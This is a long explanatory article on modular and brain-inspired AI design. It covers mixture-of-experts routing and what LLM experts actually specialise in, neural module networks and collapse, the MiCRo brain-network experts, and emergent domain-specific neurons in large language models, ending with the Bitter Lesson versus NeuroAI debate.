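HRM attracted attention partly because it beat large language models on ARC-AGI, but general-purpose models that were not designed around slow and fast modules have since overtaken it. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.68 per task, including training. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task, and in February 2026 Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

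Refinement helped the large models too. The company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that repeatedly improved its answers, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per task from $0.81 to about $30. Small recursive networks have also proved useful as components. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which limited each team's computing power, combined a language model with parts based on TRM and scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

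High scores on ARC-AGI have become harder to interpret as evidence of generalisation. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, referred to the numbers by the benchmark's colours, although the prompt did not mention ARC or its colour code. The model's training data evidently included many such puzzles. ARC Prize believes that this exposure is raising scores on both versions of the benchmark, but does not know by how much.

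For 2026 the foundation therefore introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that a system must explore to work out the goal. One contest entry described by ARC Prize uses a language model that plans its next one to four actions at a time and updates a memory of its reflections about every ten steps. This again separates fast updates from slow ones, but here the same model writes both the plans and the memory. The team can switch off each feature separately to measure its contribution.

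## Specialist modules and the router that chooses among them

HRM's designers set how fast each module ran and let training determine what it did. Other systems contain many modules of equal standing and a router that decides which one handles each input. Many of the largest language models use this arrangement, called a mixture of experts, mainly because it saves computation. It can help a system generalise only if the modules learn useful jobs and the router picks the right module. In one test, researchers fixed both the jobs and the routing in advance, and the modular network handled new combinations almost perfectly. Networks that had to learn the division of work themselves often lost much of that advantage.

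### Experts that compete

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed a system of separate networks, each of which learns to handle part of the training data. The system's output is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The router gives each expert a score $s_i$ based on the input, and the second formula turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

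If the loss measured only the error of the blended answer, the experts would have little reason to specialise. Suppose the correct answer is 10, two experts answer 9 and 7, and the router weights them equally. The blend is 8, and gradient descent pushes both experts upwards by the same amount, so each learns to make up for the other's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared every expert with the correct answer $d$ separately:

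$$L = -\log \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - E_i(x) \rVert^2}$$

This loss corrects each expert by its own error multiplied by a share. Like a responsibility in MOSAIC, the share grows with the router's weight $g_i$ and with how close the expert's output is to the target. In the example the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so nearly all the training goes to the expert that was already closer. That expert improves further on inputs of this kind, and the router learns to send it more of them.

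The procedure divided a vowel discrimination task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* compared the system with a single network on vowel recognition and also found that the system divided the task in interesting ways.

### What the experts in large language models do

In a language model, a mixture of experts usually replaces the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. The router scores all the experts for each token, keeps the best few and gives the rest zero weight, so the computer can skip them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back* that developers adopt the design mainly for this efficiency.

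Training doesn't require an expert to specialise in a subject that a person would recognise, and researchers disagree about whether any do. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine domains, such as mathematics and law, and listed the experts that three models favoured for each. In every model, the overlap between the lists for two domains averaged about 0.87, where 1 means identical lists. Most of the routing went to a "standing committee" of the same experts, whatever the subject. But by default they recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and in a multiple-choice test that token is probably much the same in every subject.

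Routing weights are also a poor guide to which expert does the work. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the same three models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, like those in Luthra's experiment, on a layer's output. Because the output is a weighted sum, the strength $f_i$ of an active feature splits exactly into one term for each expert:

$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\, (w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

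Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $w_i$ contains the autoencoder's weights for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. In layer 30, the leading expert for a token had 23% of the routing weight on average, but the leading contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the contribution.

Measured in this way, the experts looked much more specialised. One expert mainly handled Java programming. A language model classified 86.7% of a sample of its features as concerning Java, against 1.9% of features drawn from the other experts. Another concentrated on geometry. The experts did not divide neatly by school subject, though. Of the 128 experts, 21 dealt with matters of text form such as punctuation, only one had a label that mentioned art, and one combined coding algorithms with muscle fitness. Zhuo and colleagues labelled the experts of only one layer in one model.

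Herbst and colleagues reached a similar view from several models, describing experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad fields such as biology. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest why earlier studies disagreed. In six models, they found sets of neurons that mattered most for a particular domain, but these neurons were spread across experts that also served other domains. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their most important neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains.

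An expert in these models therefore seldom specialises in a broad human skill, although it may have a narrow job. These studies describe trained models and do not test whether dividing work among experts improves generalisation.

### Learning the skills and when to use them

A system of specialists must learn both the skills and which skill each input needs, and each kind of learning depends on the other. The router can learn that an expert is good at geometry only after the expert has trained on geometry problems, and the expert trains on them only if the router sends them. Early in training, experts differ only by chance, but one that is ahead may attract inputs of every kind, leaving the others too little training to catch up. Researchers call it collapse when a system leaves some of its modules largely unused.

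A designer can avoid the problem by telling the system how the task divides. In *Systematic Generalization* (2018), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps, using neural module networks, a design that Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016. The system builds a new network for each question from a set of trainable modules, and the network's layout determines how they connect.

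In the test, networks answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of five scattered letters and digits, such as "Is there an A to the left of a B?" With 36 characters and four spatial relations, there are $36 \times 35 \times 4 = 5{,}040$ possible questions. In the hardest version, each character appeared as the first item with only one partner, so training covered 144 questions and testing covered the other 4,896. Every character and relation occurred in training, and only the combinations were new. A network trained on so few pairs may learn that A always goes with B.

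All the modules had the same internal design, and each received one word of the question. In the tree layout, one module searched the picture for the first character, another searched for the second, and a third combined their results to assess the relation between them. This network answered the new questions almost perfectly. Among the general-purpose networks that could learn the task, MAC got 13.7% of the new questions wrong and FiLM 34.7%. Both had error rates under 1% when training covered every pair, so the higher error rates came from the new combinations.

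Modules alone were not enough for generalisation. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same modules in a chain, feeding the output of the first character's module into the second's, the network did barely better than guessing, though it learned the task easily when it trained on every pair. A chain probably lets the second module adapt to the first character, and the tree prevents this.

The network then had to choose between the tree and the chain. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on the hardest version for two types of module. In the Residual type, the question word sets all the module's weights, while in the Find type it only rescales the module's activity.

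| Starting probability of the tree | Residual modules | Find modules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The network generalised well if its initial chance of using the tree was at least 50%, and badly if that chance was low. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that an initial chance of 10% would be lucky on a realistic task, where the number of possible layouts grows exponentially.

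In another experiment they fixed the tree, but each module learned which words to attend to. The error rate was 27.2% when each character had one partner in training, 2.8% with two partners and 0.2% with 18. With two partners, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth failed. Slightly more varied training data can therefore replace some of the knowledge a designer would otherwise build in.

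General-purpose networks occasionally learn the division without help. In three of 15 runs on the hardest version, MAC made only about 0.5% errors, and in those runs one unit had learned to focus on the first character and another on the second. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) concludes that, without strong constraints in training, modules become coupled and do not specialise usefully.

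Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, also chose the division into modules themselves. They separated perception from navigation in a network that follows written instructions, and added artificially varied training data. On two tests where nobody had previously improved results, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 70% and 40% over the best earlier systems. The gain depended on the modules and the extra data together, and they still found systematic generalisation very difficult, even on an artificial benchmark.

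### How far training falls short

These experiments used a handful of modules on a few tasks. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models to measure the gap between the specialisation that training produces and the best possible specialisation. Each artificial task contained between two and 32 rules, and a label in the input identified which rule applied. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two inputs, so the correct answer for a given pair of numbers depended on the rule. The modular systems had one module per rule.

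| System | What sets the weight of each module |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because there are no modules |
| Modular | The module's own confidence, based on the whole input |
| Modular with a restricted router | A router that sees only the rule label |
| Perfectly specialised | The designers, who assign one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialised system performed best in most comparisons, both on familiar data and on harder data with more widely varying inputs or longer sequences. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular system usually outperformed the monolithic network, but often only slightly, and the monolithic network sometimes did better when there were few rules.

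To find out why, Mittal and colleagues measured collapse. If a system has $R$ modules and uses module $m$ for a fraction $p(m)$ of the data, then

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

With four modules, the collapse score is 0 if each does a quarter of the work, 0.6 if the least used does a tenth, and 1 if one does nothing. Collapse worsened as the number of rules grew, and so did the match between modules and rules, which was measured separately. The restricted router reduced these problems but did not solve them, even though it received only the information it needed.

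Mittal and colleagues gave every model unlimited fresh data. The theory of sample complexity described earlier predicts that modules help most when data are scarce, so the experiment may understate their value. They also used generic settings without tuning them, so a better training method might close the gap.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues that modules should arise from learned routing, because forcing the weights into clusters harms accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful jobs. Its modules compete for inputs and for a shared budget of capacity. On two sets of labelled photographs, they specialised without instruction about what each should do, but the tests used only new examples of the kinds seen in training.

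*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* tested routing in language models. Its tasks required a model to pass intermediate results between steps in particular patterns. When the researchers left one pattern out of training, the model did worse on new problems that needed it. Adding shorter problems with that pattern largely restored performance, and helped more than adding longer ones. This suggests that a model needs to practise choosing and connecting skills as well as the skills themselves.

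### Four experts named after brain networks

Another way round the problem is to label the training data. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, used labels based on the human brain. Their system, MiCRo, comes mainly from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and has four experts:

- **Language** corresponds to the language network.
- **Logic** corresponds to the multiple demand network, the areas that work harder on almost any difficult task.
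- **Social** corresponds to the theory of mind network, which people use to work out what others believe and intend.
- **World** corresponds to the default mode network, which is active during rest, remembering and imagining, and connects information over long stretches of time.

The model starts as a small trained language model with every layer copied four times, including the attention part that lets tokens exchange information. A router in each layer sends each token to one copy, so the model does about as much computation as the original but stores roughly four times as many weights.

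The first two of the three training stages used a seed dataset of only 3,055 examples, about a thousand each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. OpenAI's o1 wrote most of the step-by-step answers, and GPT-4o assigned every sentence to one of the four experts.

1. The experts trained on the seed dataset, and each sentence went to the expert that GPT-4o had chosen.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples, letting the best two experts share each token.
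3. The whole model trained on 939,000 general examples, without labels for the experts.

The third stage used about 300 times as many examples as the seed dataset. Although nothing in this stage forced the experts to keep their roles, they largely did. The router sent arithmetic mostly to the logic expert and social questions to the social expert. Early layers used the language expert for almost everything, and later layers sent tokens to the other experts, an order the researchers had not imposed.

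### Accuracy against two baselines

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with a model that had the same four copies but no brain-based labels, and with the original monolithic design. All three trained on the same total amount of data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for versions based on Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion (1B) and three billion (3B) parameters. GSM8K and Minerva test mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and BBH is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

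| Test | 1B monolithic | 1B unlabelled | 1B MiCRo | 3B monolithic | 3B unlabelled | 3B MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Minerva | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| MMLU | 29.7 | 27.1 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| BBH | 30.4 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |

Dividing the model without labels lowered scores by more than three points on average at both sizes. The brain-based labels recovered nearly all of that loss in the 1B version but less than half in the 3B version, where MiCRo scored barely higher than the unlabelled model on MMLU and BBH. Across these tests and four others, the monolithic model scored higher than MiCRo on seven of eight at each size, though many of the gaps were within the margin of error. The paper's claim that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models is better supported against the unlabelled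 baseline than against the monolithic one.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also report higher scores on a test after removing the expert least useful for that test. For some of these results, they took the best score from several removals, which tends to raise a score by luck alone.

They measured resemblance to people with CogBench, a set of ten measures from seven psychology experiments, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the human average scores 1. Overall similarity is

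$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|s_i - 1|}{\max(1, s_i)}$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score on measure $i$. A score of 0.5 and a score of 2 both count as errors of 0.5, so a model gains nothing by exceeding people. MiCRo had the highest average at both sizes, with the clearest lead in the 1B version. EPFL announced the system as a model that "thinks like we do", which goes well beyond a higher average on ten measures of behaviour.

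### Removing experts and looking for brain networks

The evidence that the experts do distinct jobs is stronger. Removing the logic expert caused a large drop on both mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the results. Removing the language expert hurt performance on most tests. Keeping only the language expert and one other also steered the model's replies, which were more sympathetic with the social expert and more analytical with the logic expert, but the evidence for this consists of selected examples.

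The routing also agreed with human judgement. People had rated 1,000 short sentences for how much each referred to someone's mental state, and these ratings correlated at 0.7 with the model's tendency to use the social expert.

Neuroscientists use a localiser to find a brain network in each person by comparing activity during two kinds of material, such as sentences and lists of nonsense words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same method to select the 10% of units in MiCRo with the strongest preference for one kind of material. The localiser for the multiple demand network picked out mainly units in the logic expert. The language localiser picked out more units in the language expert in early layers, but more in the world expert in later ones.

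The theory of mind localiser was the least successful at identifying its matching expert, the social one, though it did better in the 3B version than in the 1B one. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to reason about minds before researchers can locate that ability. The test set may also be too small, with ten pairs of passages compared with 240 for language and 100 for multiple demand. Until there is a larger test, the evidence for calling this expert social comes mainly from its training labels and from what the router sends it.

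### New tasks and larger models

MiCRo's main tests were similar to its training data, and the seed dataset included 100 problems from GSM8K. The closest experiment to a transfer test replaced the general examples in the third training stage with medical ones. On the medical questions in MMLU, which the paper classes as out-of-distribution, MiCRo scored 28.3% and the monolithic model 26.0% when both were based on Llama 1B. When both were based on OLMo-2-1B, they each scored 35.8%. These results are too weak to show that brain-like experts help with unfamiliar tasks. The experiments also did not include problems that needed a new combination of experts, which is where modules should help most if the argument for them is correct.

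Whether the method works may also depend on model size. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward part of each layer, as commercial mixtures of experts usually do, the 1B Llama model specialised as intended, but the 3B Llama and a different 1.7B model did not. Copying whole layers fixed the problem in the 3B model, the largest they tried. They propose further experts, such as one for intuitive physics, but have not yet tested adding one to a trained model.

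## Modules that form in networks built without them

MiCRo's designers had to create four experts and label data for each. An ordinary network may not need this help, because training can produce specialised parts on its own. Han, Andreas and colleagues found in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) that six large language models, which were not built with separate modules, use mostly different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. If training produces modules anyway, designers have less reason to build them in. But the result applies to about one neuron in a thousand, and it does not show that the separation helps the models generalise.

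### Earlier findings

Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues reported an early example in 2019. They trained recurrent networks, each on the same 20 tasks, which called for working memory, decision making and similar abilities. Clusters of units came to specialise in different processes, and a network could often perform one task by combining the instructions for others. But when the networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects old knowledge, each unit took part in a more mixed set of tasks, as neurons in the prefrontal cortex do.

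In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues asked why the brain has a separate area for faces. Convolutional networks trained only to recognise objects did badly on faces, and networks trained only on faces did badly on objects. Networks trained on both developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in their design was specific to faces. Other categories of picture separated to varying degrees.

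Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2021. Their method switches off as many of a trained network's weights as possible while preserving one function, to find the weights that function uses. Different functions often had their own weights, but the networks seldom reused weights when they needed the same function again. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, once for each pair. Reuse matters more for generalisation than specialisation does, because a skill that works in only one position cannot combine freely with others.

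### Locating the neurons for a task

Han and colleagues tested language models on 46 tasks in four domains, each matched to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks covered language, mostly grammar. Twenty covered formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), which in people draws on the multiple demand network. Nine were about the physical world, such as whether an object floats, and nine were about people's feelings, beliefs and relationships. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and none had built-in experts.

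Every problem came in two versions that differed in a detail and had different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". To find out whether a neuron matters, a researcher could run the first version, give that neuron the activity it had on the second, and see whether the answer changes. The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons each, so testing them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

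$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\, \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i}$$

$z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on the original problem, and $z_i'$ is its activity on the altered one. $D$ measures how much more weight the model gives to the right answer than to the answer that fits the other version of the problem.

For example, the phrase "The keys on the table" needs "are", and its altered version "The key on the table" needs "is". If a neuron has an activity of 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2, its score is $(3 - 1) \times 0.2 = 0.4$. A neuron that responded just as differently to the two nouns but had no influence on the verb would score 0.

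Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over the problems in a task on which the model got both versions right. They then kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

### Overlap and ablation

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At these rates, two lists of 1,311 neurons in the smallest model would share about 300 if the tasks came from the same domain and about 76 if they did not. Within-domain overlap was at least 3.5 times as high as cross-domain overlap in every model. Han and colleagues also had a program sort the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, and the groups largely matched the four domains.

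Neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and later layers. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers, much as MiCRo's early layers relied on its language expert. Han and colleagues think the models first work out what a sentence means and then reason about it.

Attribution patching gives only an estimate, so the researchers followed it with ablation. They disrupted the neurons that mattered for one task while the model did another, replacing each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the altered version of the second problem. Accuracy dropped by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

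| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the headline figure because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the within-domain drop to about 19 points. The evidence for a separate social module is the weakest, since the social domain's 7.9-point drop was not statistically distinguishable from the effect on other domains.

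The size of the drops also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting activity from the altered problem pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer, whereas substituting the neurons' average activity only removes information. When Han and colleagues tried the second method in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain drop shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Within-domain damage remained larger than cross-domain damage in every domain, but the model evidently kept most of its performance without these neurons.

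### Controls for ability and word meaning

The pattern might come from the test materials rather than the models, so Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right on 77% of the language problems, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 scored lower on those three types because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

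GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the test materials alone do not produce the four domains. The comparison supports few other conclusions, because a model that does not distinguish two problems would not be expected to have neurons that track the difference. GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models and was trained differently.

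Another possibility is that tasks in a domain share neurons because they share vocabulary. Social problems mention people and feelings, for example, while physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways and grouped the tasks by each measure. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance.

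| Basis for sorting the tasks | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning, from a separate language model | 0.39 |
| Word meaning, from standard word vectors | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input codes for words | 0.04 |

Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But the effect of domain was much smaller when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning (0.14 on a standardised scale) than when they controlled for any of the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). A better measure of meaning might explain even more of the overlap.

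Another possibility is that some of the shared neurons serve to copy the tasks' format, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples and a final case to label.

### How far the separation goes

The separation is strongest among the few most important neurons and weakens as the lists get longer. The last column of this table gives the overlap expected between two lists of the same length with neurons picked at random.

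| Share of neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues point out that longer lists overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only a small part of the 10.2% in the last row. Even at the strictest cut-off, tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than random lists would. Disrupting 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points outside it. The models seem to have small specialised groups of neurons on top of a large amount of shared machinery.

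Han and colleagues also chose the four domains in advance and set the sorting program to make four groups. The high match shows that these domains divide the tasks well, but a different set of tasks might have divided differently. They acknowledge that neuroscientists have not tested many of the tasks in a brain scanner, so the link between a task and a brain network is often an informed guess.

The study covers only half of the working definition of a module. It showed that groups of neurons have different functions and that ablating one group has little effect on the others' tasks, but it did not measure how the groups connect. It also looked only at feed-forward neurons at the last token before the answer, which leaves out the attention heads that move information between words.

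None of the 46 tasks tested whether specialisation causes generalisation. Results from the six models hint that the two need not go together. OLMo-2-32B had the sharpest separation, with 5.9 times as much overlap within domains as across them, but it passed the accuracy threshold on the fewest tasks (35). Qwen2.5-72B, the only model to pass all 46, had a ratio of 4.1. Six models are too few to settle the question, and each ratio covers only the tasks that its model passed. A stronger test would follow one model through training to see whether separation appears before or after its skills improve, then discourage separation in a second model and compare how both handle unfamiliar problems.

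Other studies that Han and colleagues cite found weaker or less complete separation. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain-scanning research to find language-selective neurons in language models. Disrupting those neurons damaged the models' language abilities, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. In 2026 Michael Hanna and colleagues compared grammar and word meaning with tasks that use language for reasoning or recalling facts, and found only some separation. The findings may differ because of the categories chosen, since "using language" covers several abilities that depend on different brain networks.

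### Why modules might form

One explanation is that modules form under pressure to limit wiring, which a brain has to grow, supply with energy and wait for signals to cross. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used simulated evolution to test whether this pressure alone could make networks modular. In the main experiment, networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both halves contained an object. In 50 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with less total wiring, although wiring affected selection only a quarter of the time.

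After 25,000 generations, the modularity score $Q$ was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. The networks placed the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In a wider search, Clune and colleagues found many non-modular networks that performed perfectly, which explains why rewarding performance alone did not lead to modules.

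They then changed the question to whether either half contained an object. Networks evolved with the wiring cost typically adapted in 3 generations, and those evolved without it in 65. The reverse change took 12 generations with the wiring cost and about 220 without it. The wiring cost therefore sped up adaptation, but the new task consisted of the same two subproblems, which suits a network divided into left and right. As in the 2015 experiment with summer and winter foods, the cost also left the networks with fewer connections, so modularity may not explain the whole gain.

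A wiring cost can also produce clusters that have no function. When the task required information from all eight pixels at once, the cost still raised $Q$, though by less.

Neural activity also uses energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so it saves some by activating only a small group of neurons for each task. Training an ordinary language model does not penalise long connections or active neurons. Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation does not require an energy limit. Such a limit may still contribute to specialisation in brains, and the Poisson-noise study showed that adding a penalty on activity can produce modules in an artificial network.

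Some modules may form without the demands of a task. Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete showed in 2025 that separate groups of grid cells can arise from local connections and a property that changes smoothly across the tissue.

Han and colleagues favour the explanation that language models form modules because of the demands of their task. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, judge their motives and decide whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If the same neurons handled all three, the signals could become confused, and the skills would also be subject to the interference between tasks described earlier.

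An older theory is that networks become modular when the problems they face vary. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks whose goal kept changing. Each new goal combined the same subproblems differently, and the networks became modular. Clune and colleagues found that combining such changes with a wiring cost produced more modularity than either did alone. They also cite evidence that the modularity of bacteria's chemical networks correlates with how often their environment changes. Ordinary text may have a similar effect on language models, because legal judgments, physics exercises and novels require different mixtures of the same skills. Han and colleagues did not vary the training data, so the roles of interference and changing mixtures remain untested in their models.

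### Building structure in or leaving it to training

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against built-in structure in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the problem into their systems. General methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, later outperformed these systems by a wide margin. Sutton concluded that designers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure itself.

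The successes of vision transformers and reasoning models against more brain-like designs fit this account. More directly, Han and colleagues found that general training gave ordinary models a division of labour much like the one MiCRo's designers imposed with built-in experts.

The transformer is the most successful design in AI and one of the least like a brain. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, notes that transformers have no recurrent connections, no working memory of their own and no internal sense of time. Their attention step also multiplies one set of activities by another, which is awkward for neurons to do. The essay acknowledges that AI took important ideas from neuroscience, including convolution and the storage of knowledge in connection weights, but predicts that the two fields will continue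 to diverge.

Sutton's argument is weaker against modules than against hand-written knowledge, because a designer can fix how a network is divided and still let each part learn its own contents. Convolutional networks work this way, and Sutton counts convolution among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems kept.

Supporters of brain-derived design reply that scaling helps only if the system being scaled is a good one. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call neuroscience a long-standing driver of progress in AI and ask for investment in NeuroAI, their name for basic research that joins the two fields. The paper's 27 authors include Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Hawkins. In the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, they propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must interact with the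 world as skilfully as a living one. Their strongest evidence is that animals easily move through unfamiliar places and handle objects, abilities that have been harder to develop in machines than chess or essay writing.

The historical part of this argument is weaker. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes it most strongly, claiming that perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers each brought new capabilities, that none came from scaling an earlier design, and that all began in academic research. The last point is wrong about transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The opening clip of Brain Inspired's *BI 198 Tony Zador*, a podcast interview with the neuroscientist who led the 2022 paper, describes transformers as "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI.

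The paper also argues that because language and reasoning use different brain systems, designs centred on language may face limits that language tests will not reveal. Han and colleagues' results count against part of this, since models trained mainly on text developed partly separate neurons for grammar and reasoning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, leaves open how separate language and reasoning need to be in AI.

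The better evidence concerns interference. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and further training tends to damage what it already knows, whereas people update their memories daily and lose little. But the workshop concluded with a call for research and presented no experiment showing that a brain-like system would do better.

Measurements of how much AI still takes from neuroscience are also open to dispute. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) describes a citation analysis that found a real and growing connection between the fields. A commentary listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page objects that citations may understate the influence, because people who move between the fields carry ideas with them. For example, David Sussillo, one of Zador's co-authors, worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post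 at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an October interview with Sussillo, has a caption suggesting that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

The brain's influence on past designs does not show that its division into modules is the part worth copying. Machine learning usually relies on one simple loss, but Adam Marblestone, another co-author, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that evolution may have given different brain areas many specific losses, which switch on at different stages of development. If this hunch is right, designers should borrow what each part of the brain learns to do and when, and could leave much of the wiring to training.
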